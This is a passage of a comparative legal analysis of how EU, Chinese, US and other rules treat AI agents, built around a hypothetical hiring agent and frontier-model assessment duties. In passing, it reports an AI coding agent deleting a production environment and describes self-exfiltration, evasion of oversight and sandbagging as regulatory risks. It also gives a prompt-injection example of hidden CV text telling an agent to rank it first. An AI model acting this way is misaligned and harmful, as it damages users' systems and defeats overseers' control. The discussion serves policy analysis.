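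Article 25 also requires the provider of a purpose-built hiring agent and the model developer to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. This partly addresses the problem described earlier, that the provider does not know how the developer trained the model. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt from this requirement unless the component is a general-purpose model.

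### The dates now in force

The high-risk duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, instead of 2 August 2026, and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products, instead of 2 August 2027. The European Parliament and Council said they delayed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The bans in Article 5 and the disclosure duties in Article 50 already apply.

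If a system reaches the market before the new dates, the high-risk rules apply to it only after a significant change in its design. Once one copy has been lawfully sold, the same exemption covers later copies of the same type and model. A provider that launches its hiring agent in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it to private employers without a conformity assessment, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

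This exemption suits a machine better than an agent that changes several times a month. If a new version of the underlying model counts as a significant change, the exemption may last only weeks. If it does not, the agent could stay exempt for years while many small updates turn it into something quite different.

### The hiring agent and a room-booking agent

The hiring agent is clearly high-risk. Point 4(a) of Annex III covers systems for recruiting or selecting people, in particular for filtering applications and evaluating candidates, and the agent does both. It also profiles applicants, so no exemption is available. The European Commission's draft guidelines give a very similar example, a tool that scores and ranks CVs for recruiters who can overrule it. That tool is high-risk because its rankings are a main input to the decision. The case for classifying the hiring agent as high-risk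 is even stronger, because it sends some rejections without anyone reading the CV.

Now suppose the provider removes the connection to the personnel database and sells the same software to book meeting rooms. The model and most of the code are unchanged, but Annex III does not list room booking, so the provider does not need an exemption. It should still make sure that its sales materials mention only rooms. A small change of task could reverse the result. According to Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI*, a law firm's analysis, the Commission treats algorithms that schedule workers' shifts as presumptively high-risk.

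| Question | Hiring agent | Room-booking agent |
|---|---|---|
| AI system under Article 3(1)? | Yes | Yes |
| Banned under Article 5? | No, unless it reads candidates' emotions | No |
| High-risk under Article 6? | Yes, under Annex III, point 4(a) | No, if its provider limits it to rooms |
| Disclosure under Article 50? | Yes, to candidates | Yes, if it writes to people |
| Who is the provider? | The company that sells it | The same company, unless the employer gives the agent a high-risk purpose |

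The disclosure duties have applied since 2 August 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary by another law firm, COBALT. If an agent deals directly with people, its provider must design it to inform them that it is an AI, unless this is obvious. Providers must also mark text, images and other content that their agents generate so that software can recognise it as AI-made. Providers with systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking.

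From 2 December 2027, the hiring agent's provider must also

- manage risks throughout the agent's life (Article 9), by a process that a later section describes;
- use data that meet quality criteria and examine them for bias (Article 10);
- write technical documentation and make the agent log what it does (Articles 11 and 12);
- give employers instructions that explain the agent's abilities and limits (Article 13);
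- design it so that people can oversee it (Article 14);
- achieve suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15);
- run a quality management system, complete a conformity assessment and register the agent before sale, then monitor it and report serious incidents.

The data requirement will be difficult for a provider that does not train the model itself, because the model's developer chose the training data long before anyone planned the hiring agent. The provider can at least control which CVs it uses for testing.

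The employer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the agent, monitor how it performs and keep its logs for at least six months. It must tell its staff before using the agent in the workplace, and tell applicants that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them. A rejected applicant can ask for an explanation of the agent's role. But the Act does not require most private employers to assess the agent's effect on fundamental rights, an omission that *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) criticises. A city council using the same agent would have to do that assessment.

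National authorities would supervise the hiring agent. If the same company or corporate group made both the model and the agent, the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, would generally supervise it instead.

### Data protection and cybersecurity law

The employer using the hiring agent cannot wait until December 2027 to comply with EU rules, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to every CV the agent reads. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that significantly affect people and involve no human judgement. An automatic rejection is very likely such a decision. The employer would need a permitted ground, such as the applicant's explicit consent, and safeguards that include a way to reach a person. The employer will usually also have to carry out a data protection impact assessment before using such a system.

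Data protection law can make it harder to check for discrimination. A provider that wants to compare selection rates between ethnic groups needs to know applicants' ethnicity, which the GDPR protects especially strictly. The amended AI Act allows providers and deployers to use such data to detect and correct bias when no other data, including synthetic data, will do. They must secure the data, keep it from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias. This permission also covers systems that are not high-risk.

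The Cyber Resilience Act sets cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements, which include many kinds of software. An agent that meets them also satisfies the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements where the two overlap. Nannini and colleagues add the NIS2 Directive, which imposes security duties on organisations in important sectors, and several laws on data and online platforms. They advise providers to begin with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects, because which laws apply depends largely on what the agent does. The room-booking agent's inventory would be short, but it would include the names and calendars of staff, so the GDPR applies too.

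### Whether the Act fits agents

Gardhouse and colleagues accept that the Act covers most agents, but object that it relies on the assumptions about tools described earlier. They conclude that policymakers will have to change course soon. Nannini and colleagues think legislators deliberately chose not to create a separate category for agents. In their view, legislators defined AI systems by what the systems do so that the definition would not need updating with every new design, and the Act already addresses the risks of agents in principle.

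The accuracy requirement is a good test of this disagreement. Gardhouse and Oueslati point out that accuracy presupposes a correct answer, and that there isn't one when an agent allocating housing assistance has to balance speed, fairness and fraud prevention. There is no single correct ranking of 2,000 job applicants either, but a tester can check whether a CV gets the same score when it is laid out in one column as in two, and whether equally qualified men and women get similar scores. The requirement therefore still has some meaning for the hiring agent, even if nobody can measure its accuracy as a percentage of right answers.

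They also criticise the Act for naming familiar attacks, such as tampering with training data, but not prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent will read. An applicant could, for example, add white text to a CV telling the agent to rank it first. The Act's general wording covers this better than they suggest, because Article 15 also mentions inputs designed to cause a model to make a mistake. Their objection to the oversight rules is more persuasive. The Act requires a way to stop a high-risk system, but stopping the hiring agent does not recall the rejections it has already sent.

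Gardhouse and Oueslati would address many of these problems through technical standards and guidance from the AI Office, neither of which requires a new law. For example, a standard could require the hiring agent to hold each rejection for a day so that a recruiter has time to stop it. According to Nannini and colleagues, the European standards bodies were aiming to finish the main standards in the last quarter of 2026.

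Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. This seems right for recruitment, because a provider cannot tell whether its agent has begun to discriminate without knowing how the agent's rankings have changed.

Standards for high-risk systems don't apply to agents outside that category. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a production environment and caused a 13-hour regional outage in the company's cloud service, according to Gardhouse and Oueslati. Nannini and colleagues' table of the laws that apply to common agents lists coding agents under the disclosure duties and sometimes the Cyber Resilience Act, but not under the high-risk rules. The AI Act would not normally require a coding agent's provider to assess the agent's risks before release, although the developer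 of the underlying model might have separate duties.

The critics' strongest point is that Annex III sorts systems by area of use, whereas the damage an agent can do also depends on what it can access and whether anyone can undo its actions. A broad definition of an AI system does not help, because the gap is in the list of high-risk uses, and the Commission can add new uses only within the existing eight areas. Legislators could model a test for high-risk agents on the ban on sexual images, which takes account of what a system can foreseeably do and whether it has reasonable safeguards. Such a test would cover a coding agent that can delete a production system. It might also cover thousands of harmless office assistants, unless legislators limit it to agents with a minimum level of access.

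## How other countries' rules treat agents

Unlike the EU, China's government has written a policy specifically for AI agents. In most other countries, agents fall under rules on automated decisions, personal data or employment that legislators wrote for simpler software. The main points of comparison are whether the rules name agents, whether they are binding, who must comply, and whether anyone must assess the risks before launch.

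### China's policy on agents

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the country's internet, issued Implementation Opinions on agents with two other agencies on 8 May 2026. The Opinions define agents as systems "capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution", according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*. The hiring agent appears to fit this definition, since it decides who gets an interview and then sends the invitation.

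The Opinions both promote and restrain agents. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official warns that agents' autonomy and broad permissions bring risks of privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control. The official also cites a government target of more than 70% adoption for agents and similar applications by 2027. Geopolitechs describes the approach as "deploy first, govern along the way".

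The Opinions call for clear boundaries between decisions that only the user may make, decisions the agent may make with the user's authorisation, and decisions it may make alone. For example, an employer could let only managers make job offers, require a recruiter to approve rejections, and let the agent book interviews by itself. The user must also be able to know what the agent does on its own and have the final say over it. In recruitment, the user is the employer, so this principle doesn't give applicants either of these rights.

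How strictly the authorities supervise an agent depends on where people use it. In sensitive sectors and key industries, regulators will decide which uses to permit and can require filing (registration with the authorities), testing and recalls. Geopolitechs expects these areas to include finance, healthcare, government services and the courts. For entertainment and office work, the Opinions rely on companies' own compliance assessments, reports to the authorities, and rules set by platforms and industry bodies. Recruitment is hard to place because it is office work for the employer but can decide whether an applicant has an income.

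These are more instructions to officials than duties for companies. Many items tell agencies to "explore" or "study" something, and the stricter measures depend on other laws and standards. Xinhua's official announcement, *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), calls the document "guidelines". The government's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, issued in September 2026, also covers agents and is also voluntary. But a law professor interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) calls it a benchmark that regulators may follow, so companies take some risk by ignoring it.

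China may introduce more detailed rules. AI Safety China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that a major Chinese standards body has published a 90-page report identifying 11 threats to agent safety and proposing eight new standards. Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese experts think American fears of agents escaping control are overstated, because people can limit an agent's computing power, credit and permissions, or shut it down. How well each limit works depends on the agent. For example, a credit limit would not stop an agent from sending wrongful rejections, which cost almost nothing to send, but denying it permission to send letters would.

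### Assessments that Chinese law requires

China's binding rules apply to particular kinds of service or activity, and an agent may fall under several of them or none. The best known are the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Article 17 requires a provider to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people.

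An earlier draft required providers to apply for this assessment before offering a service (Library of Congress, 2023). The final Article 17 does not itself specify the timing, but an article on Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' commentary, calls the assessment a pivotal step in entering the market.

The hiring agent probably does not need this assessment. The measures exclude companies that use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, and this exclusion covers an employer's internal use. The agent's letters to applicants make the exclusion less certain, but ranking CVs has little to do with public opinion. It is less clear whether a careers chatbot open to everyone would need the assessment. The CAC does enforce its rules on AI content, and in 2026 it sanctioned apps including Jianying and Jimeng AI for labelling violations, according to *China's CAC Moves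 to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026).

China's rules on ethics review, issued in spring 2026, could require an assessment much earlier. They apply to AI research and development that may pose ethical risks, for example to human dignity or health. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, the project's leader must submit a risk assessment and an emergency plan to the organisation's ethics committee or an outside review centre. The reviewers normally have 30 days to approve the project, require changes or reject it. They must check for discrimination, including in access to opportunities, which is the main risk of a hiring agent.

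This review takes place before the work begins, while the EU's conformity assessment comes later, before sale. There may be no agent to test at the time of the review, so reviewers can judge the plan but not how the agent treats real CVs. They normally look at the project again within 12 months. If a minor change does not worsen the balance of risk and benefit, two or more committee members can give it a simplified review. This suits an agent that changes often better than a full review each time.

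Some projects also need a second review by outside experts. The list of these projects includes highly autonomous decision systems for settings that involve risks to safety or health, but recruitment is not on it. The hiring agent's provider might therefore need approval only from its own committee. The rules require the committee to work independently, but its members may still hesitate to reject a product their employer wants to sell.

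The employer's duty is clearer under data protection law. China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 requires an organisation to carry out an impact assessment before it uses personal information for automated decisions. It does not mention agents, but it covers an employer that uses one to rank job applicants.

### Humanlike services and the withdrawal of custom agents

China's clearest example of assessment before launch concerns AI companions. Rules in force since 15 July 2026 cover services that simulate a person's character and communication style to provide ongoing emotional interaction. As Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains, the provider must carry out a safety assessment and send the report to the provincial internet regulator:

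- before launching the service or adding such features to an existing one;
- when new technology significantly changes the service;
- when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users;
- when it poses risks to national security or the public interest, or when the CAC requires an assessment for another reason.

The assessment must cover matters such as training data, protection of minors and elderly people, and the response to users in crisis. Provincial regulators review the assessment reports each year and can inspect a provider that has not done a required assessment. App stores must check that a service has completed its assessment and filing before they list it.

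Days before the rules took effect, ByteDance and Alibaba announced that they would withdraw the custom agents in their Doubao and Qwen apps. In *Are we human?*, Chen (2026) reports that ByteDance attributed the change to "product function adjustments" and notes that the timing coincided with the new rules. Alibaba's notice mentioned "humanlike interactive agents". In *Love, Simulated*, Roeingh (2026) treats the withdrawals as a result of the rules and reports that Tencent had closed a similar service on 30 June. The rules very likely contributed to both withdrawals.

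The fines are too small to explain the withdrawals on their own. They usually range from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000), with a maximum of 200,000 yuan for harm to life or health. That is very little for ByteDance, whose Doubao app had roughly 345 million monthly users. Having a service suspended or removed from app stores would cost the company much more.

Many of these products were "agents" only in the sense that users could give a chatbot a name, a character and a set of skills. Some were tutors or assistants, and Chen notes that the rules exclude workplace and education tools that do not involve sustained emotional interaction. Roeingh finds that phrase vague and says providers had to draw the line themselves. The companies may have withdrawn useful products because checking millions of user-made characters would have been hard. Some users lost companions they had talked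 to for years, while some parents of younger users were relieved.

The hiring agent falls outside these rules because it is a work tool, but the list of events that require an assessment would be useful for agents in general. The list covers both growth and software changes, although legislators would have to count the people an agent affects as well as its users. If 500 employers each gave the hiring agent to ten recruiters, it would have only 5,000 users but process a million applications a month.

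Industry promises cover more kinds of agent but bind companies less. In July 2026 the China Internet Association released a pact on agents and personal data, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026). On 4 November, 20 organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and a government research institute, launched a broader one. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists its eight measures, which include security, user protection and ways for agents to work together, but no specific duty to assess an agent before release. The founding companies agreed to oversight by industry associations and the public. If an agent causes harm, Chinese courts will ask whether its provider was at fault, under a court opinion described in Yablonskaya's *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue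 2 (October 2026)* (2026). A later section covers that opinion.

### Identity standards in China and the United States

Agents often use people's accounts. If the hiring agent sends rejections from a recruiter's mailbox, the log shows the recruiter's name, and the agent may have all the recruiter's permissions. With its own identity, the agent could have permission to send invitations but not rejections, and other systems could record which actions it took.

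China released a national standard for connecting agents on 26 June 2026. It has seven parts, including one on identity codes (Cao, 2026, *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard*), and covers how agents find one another, work together and use tools (Li, 2026, *China unveils national AI agent standards to accelerate interoperable AI ecosystem*). The Chinese news outlet 界面 describes all seven parts as guidance standards (2026, *给“AI”发身份证，国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布*), so they do not oblige every company to register its agents. The May Opinions also propose exploring a registration platform that would record an agent's developer, capabilities and compliance certificates.

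The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards but does not regulate companies, began its AI Agent Standards Initiative in early 2026. SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026) reports that NIST wants industry to lead the work and that identity and authorisation are a key focus. NIST started with consultations, asking companies about security threats, human supervision, testing and incident response, and planning listening sessions for finance, healthcare and education.

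NIST also published a concept paper on agent identity, with comments due by 2 April. The law firm Pillsbury says the project may lead to a demonstration of how existing systems for managing logins and permissions could work for agents. None of this is binding, but NIST's frameworks often influence what government and corporate buyers demand and what supervisors expect. For example, an employer could require the hiring agent to meet a future NIST standard before buying it.

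Identities would make harm easier to trace to an agent, which would strengthen liability in Shavell's formula. But they would not show whether the model, the provider's instructions or the employer's criteria caused a wrongful rejection. They also do little to prevent mistakes by an agent that stays within its permissions. A security executive quoted by SiliconANGLE argues that standards need to be combined with continuous testing and simulated attacks.

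### American law on automated hiring

The United States has no federal statute on agents. Federal employment law bans discrimination whether a person or a program selects the candidates, but it does not generally require an employer to assess the software before using it. States and cities have added rules on automated decisions. These rules do not single out agents, and most place the main duties on the employer.

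New York City has one of the most specific rules. An employer may use an automated tool that substantially assists or replaces its own judgement in hiring only if an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The auditor compares results by sex and by race or ethnicity, and the employer must publish a summary and notify candidates. The hiring agent would need this audit, but the audit might not reveal that the agent misreads two-column CVs unless one of the groups compared uses that layout more often.

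California's privacy regulations are broader. A business large enough to fall under the state's privacy law must assess the risks before using automated technology to replace, or substantially replace, human decisions about hiring. From January 2027, it must also notify applicants and, in some cases, let them opt out. Illinois relies more on correcting problems afterwards. Since January 2026, it has banned employers from using AI in ways that result in discrimination and required them to tell applicants about its use, but it doesn't require them to assess the risks first.

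Colorado's AI Act, passed in 2024, went further than any of these. It originally required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems, including those used in hiring. Most deployers also had to complete an impact assessment, repeat it each year and update it after a substantial change. In 2025 the legislature postponed the law's start from February 2026 to 30 June 2026. Pressure for a narrower replacement continued, so employers should check the current text before relying on the original duties or that date.

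The federal government opposes some of these laws. A December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that the administration considers harmful, and criticised Colorado's law by name. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, so employers still have to comply with them unless a court or Congress intervenes.

### South Korea, the United Kingdom and Australia

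South Korea's general AI law, the AI Basic Act, took effect on 22 January 2026. It has no separate category for agents, but it defines AI systems as having varying levels of autonomy. Its "high-impact" category includes systems that make significant judgements about people, such as hiring or lending decisions. Companies that develop AI or offer products and services based on it must check in advance whether their system is high-impact. If it is, they must manage its risks, arrange human oversight, keep records and be able to explain its results as far as technically possible.

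The law requires these companies only to make an effort to carry out a separate assessment of the system's effect on fundamental rights. It encourages these assessments by telling public bodies to favour products that have had one. The government has also promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines. The hiring agent's provider therefore has binding duties, but it can probably launch without the full assessment that the EU will require.

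The United Kingdom has no general AI statute and leaves agents to existing regulators. In a January 2026 report on agents, the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, stressed that organisations remain responsible for how their agents handle personal data. Employers must assess the data protection impact before starting any processing likely to pose a high risk to people, which would normally include automatically rejecting job applicants. Recent legal changes have loosened the limits on such decisions, but applicants can still contest them and ask for a person to step in.

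In January 2026, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms, began reviewing how AI, including agents that act for customers, could change retail finance. It has preferred to apply its existing rules on customer outcomes and senior managers' responsibility rather than write new ones for AI. A bank is responsible for an agent that moves a customer's savings, but no general rule requires the regulator to approve the agent before the bank uses it.

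Australia's government also decided, in December 2025, to rely mainly on existing laws, after earlier proposing mandatory safeguards for high-risk AI. Then an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare data portal, and Information Age reported in November 2026 that the government was planning a crackdown. Separately, from 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must disclose in their privacy policies when they use computer programs and personal information to make decisions that significantly affect people.

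### What the differences mean for the hiring agent

Singapore published a voluntary framework for agents in January 2026. A later section uses it to do an assessment. HKU's *Chinese AI Agents Guidelines* (2026) calls Singapore's approach bottom-up and China's top-down. The table shows how each jurisdiction would treat the hiring agent.

| Jurisdiction | Do the rules name agents? | Are they binding? | Who carries the main duty? | Assessment before launch or use? |
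|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Not the AI Act, but the Commission's draft guidelines do | The Act is; the guidelines are not | Provider, with some duties for the employer | Data protection assessment now; conformity assessment from December 2027 |
| China | The 2026 Opinions and standards do | The Opinions and standards are not; data and ethics rules are | Employer for personal data; developer for ethics review | Yes for personal data; ethics review if the project poses ethical risks |
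| US, federal | NIST's initiative does | No; general employment law is | Employer | No general duty |
| US, states and cities | Generally no | Yes | Mostly the employer | Yes in New York City and for many employers in California; no in Illinois |
| South Korea | No | Yes | Companies that develop AI or offer it in products | Check of its category required; rights assessment encouraged |
| United Kingdom | Regulators' reports do | The reports are not; data protection law is | Employer | Yes, for personal data |
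| Australia | No | Privacy and employment law are | Employer | No general duty for private employers |
| Singapore | Yes | No | Organisations that build or use agents | Recommended |

So far, most binding laws do not mention agents, and most documents that do are voluntary. This matters less for recruitment, because older laws on hiring and personal data already cover an agent that ranks applicants. But a coding agent that can delete a company's records may have no access to personal data and make no decisions about individuals. In most of these places, it could be sold without any legally required assessment of the agent itself.

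The larger difference for the hiring agent is who must assess it. Data protection and employment laws leave the assessment to the employer, which cannot see how the provider tested the agent. The EU will require the provider to assess the product once, before sale, while 500 employers in England might each assess the same agent with less information. Separate assessments can still be useful, because employers set different criteria and connect the agent to different databases. They would work better if the provider gave every employer its test results, including selection rates by group and scores for the same CV in different layouts.

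A provider that wants to sell the agent in all these places could prepare one set of evidence for the strictest place and adapt it for the others. It could also launch first in Australia, where it would face the fewest checks, and use what it learned to prepare for Europe. Any mistakes that an earlier assessment might have found would then affect Australian applicants.

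## What developers of the most capable models must assess, and by when

The provider of a hiring agent can test how it ranks CVs, but only the model developer can fully examine the underlying model. Four laws impose duties on the developers of the most capable models: the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. They cover large-scale dangers, such as help with biological weapons or an AI system that people can no longer control. All four call for some assessment by the day a model goes on the market. They differ in how much earlier the work must start and who checks it.

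### Which models the laws cover

The AI Act's extra duties apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk, the EU's term for large-scale risk from the most capable models. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to be in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, based on criteria in Annex XIII that include the model's level of autonomy, the tools it can use and the number of businesses that use it. A smaller model could therefore come under these duties partly because it works well as an agent.

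The states define frontier models only by the computing power used to train them. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, sets the threshold at more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU figure. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, use the same number. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ calculations would normally create duties for its developer in the EU but not in these states, however well it could act on its own.

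Most of the state duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A well-funded start-up with few sales is exempt from these duties, but it must still publish basic facts about its model and report critical safety incidents. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update these definitions.

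Autonomy does affect which risks the state laws cover. The laws address "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable danger that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft or extortion without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user. The agent in the earlier example that caused $500 million of damage to bank records would not meet the damage threshold. A hiring agent that wrongly rejected 120,000 people would not qualify either, because being denied a job is neither an injury nor property damage.

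### From identifying risks to reporting them in the EU

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers to evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act does not specify how to do this, so the Commission published a more detailed Code of Practice in July 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code on systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure such models. The Code is voluntary, but developers that do not sign it must show another way that they comply with Article 55.

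A developer that follows the Code begins by identifying risks. It must always include four:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

The developer also looks for other systemic risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. The Code gives discrimination as a possible example. But a systemic risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Much older software could also misread a CV laid out in two columns, so the developer of the model behind the hiring agent would probably not have to assess that fault.

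For each risk, the developer writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. A scenario for loss of control might describe a model that works as a coding agent inside a company and copies itself to an outside server. The Code lists model features that could make such a scenario more likely, including the ability to operate autonomously, plan far ahead, use tools and evade oversight. It also lists circumstances outside the model, such as the tools people give it and how closely they supervise it.

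The developer then tests the model. The Code requires test conditions that match the expected use, including equivalent tools and connecting code, so a developer that plans to sell the model for agents that browse the web and send email can't rely on questions typed into a chat window. The developer must try to bring out everything the model can do, at least as skilfully as the people who might misuse it, and guard against the model deliberately performing badly in tests. Testers should also get the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code suggests that allowing at least 20 business days for testing is appropriate for most risks and methods. Independent outside testers must also take part, unless the model is no more dangerous than one that has already passed, or the developer searched early and found nobody qualified.

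The developer uses the results to estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, either in numbers or in words such as "unlikely" and "high". It then decides whether the risk is acceptable by comparing the model with tiers it defined beforehand, mostly by capability. One tier for cyberattacks might be the ability to break into a well-defended company network without help. The developer must leave a safety margin because tests can miss abilities and safeguards can fail.

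Under Measure 4.2, the developer may continue developing, selling or using the model only if it has found the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict or withhold the model, and repeat the assessment.

Finally, the developer sends a Model Report to the AI Office. The report gives the developer's reasons for going ahead, the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold, and the test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The samples let a regulator see what the model did instead of relying on a score. But the developer has still chosen the tiers, run most of the tests and decided that the result was good enough.

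### Published plans in the three states

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the three state laws share one template. Each requires a large developer to write a "frontier AI framework", publish it on its website and comply with it, but none directly orders the developer to run a particular test. In the framework, the company explains how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects the model from theft. The company reviews the framework every year.

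A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model. Every frontier developer must include details such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It must do the same for a "substantially modified" version of an existing model, but it explains in its own framework how it decides what counts as substantial.

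How much a developer must assess therefore depends largely on what its framework promises. A company that commits to a month of outside testing breaks the law if it skips the testing, while one that makes only a vague promise has few specific commitments it could violate. This gives lawyers a reason to keep frameworks vague. New York's law reduces that incentive slightly by requiring the framework to describe the company's methods "in detail", a phrase missing from the California and Illinois laws.

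A developer can also change the promises in its framework, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Read literally, this rule would let a company loosen its framework on 25 May, release a model on 1 June, and publish and justify the change on 24 June. The bans on materially false or misleading statements would limit what the company could say in the meantime.

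### Models that stay inside the company

The state laws also cover models that a developer uses for its own work. The framework must explain how the developer reviews its assessments before it deploys a model or uses it "extensively internally", and how it manages the risk that such a model evades oversight. None of the laws defines "extensively", but a model that writes most of a company's code would surely qualify, and one that five researchers are trying out probably would not.

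Large developers must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The summaries go to the emergency management agencies in California and Illinois and to a new office for AI developers in New York. California lets the developer set another reasonable schedule, but in New York a different schedule needs the office's agreement. The phrase "any assessment" leaves a gap, because a company that has not done one has nothing to summarise, although it may be breaking its own framework.

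The EU Code applies its rule on acceptable risk to development and use as well as sale. During development, it requires only lighter tests, such as automated ones, at points the developer chooses, such as when training has used a certain amount of computing power or when staff first get access. The full assessment is due before the model goes on the market. The next section covers models that never go on the market, including the Act's exemption for research.

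### One release under four laws

Suppose a large developer plans to release a model in all four places on 1 June 2027, and it realises in January that the training will pass 10²⁵ calculations. Article 52 of the AI Act gives it two weeks to notify the Commission. If it follows the Code, it must have its safety framework approved internally within four weeks of that notice and at least two weeks before the release. It has to start the main tests by about 4 May to give testers their 20 business days. It must complete the full assessment before 1 June.

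The AI Office should receive the Model Report by the day of release. If the Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the full report can arrive as late as 22 June, 15 business days after release, but the company must send an interim version with its reasons for going ahead with the release. The Office could therefore be reading the test results three weeks after customers started using the model.

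In the three states, the developer could publish its assessment summary when it releases the model. California and New York would also require its framework to be on its website by then. Illinois would not, because its framework requirement starts in 2028. Throughout 2027, the Illinois report must therefore summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require. Most developers will presumably use the one they wrote for California.

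Now suppose that in September the developer enables the model to operate a computer by itself. The Code lists access to additional tools as a possible reason for a new assessment. If the developer deliberately makes a material change of this kind, it must finish the assessment before customers get the change. The states would require a new report only if the change counted as substantial under the developer's framework. The EU's trigger therefore suits agents much better, since a new tool can matter more than a new model. It works less well when someone else adds the tool. For example, if the hiring agent's provider connects the same model to an employer's payroll, the model developer may never find out.

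| | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties start | 2 August 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Calculations used in training | 10²⁵, or designation by the Commission | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Assessment at release | Full assessment finished before release; report to AI Office by release, with up to 15 business days' delay | Public summary by release | Public summary by release | Public summary by release |
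| Internal use | Lighter tests during development | Summary to the state, normally every three months | Summary to the state, normally every three months | Summary to the state, normally every three months |
| Required outside check | Independent testing before release, with exceptions | None | None | Yearly audit of compliance |
| Highest main penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
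| Can an authority refuse a release in advance? | No | No | No | No |

The entries for the EU assume that the developer follows the Code. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Act's duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, and developers of models released before the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply. SB 53 does not state a start date, but Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) gives it as 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

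Large companies face much higher penalties in the EU than in the states. A developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue could be fined about $600 million in the EU, while a first violation in any of the states would cost it at most $1 million, about half an hour's revenue. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the state penalties. Fines for several violations would add up, and a public lawsuit over safety could drive away customers, but the state fines alone would hardly persuade a company to delay a profitable release.

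### The yearly audit in Illinois

Illinois is the first state to require an outside audit of these developers. A large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have experience working with technical experts in frontier model safety.

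The auditor gets access to all materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company can require the auditor to read them on company premises without taking notes. In its report, the auditor states whether the company has substantially complied with the law's requirements on frameworks, transparency reports and internal use, describes any material deviations, and assesses the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state.

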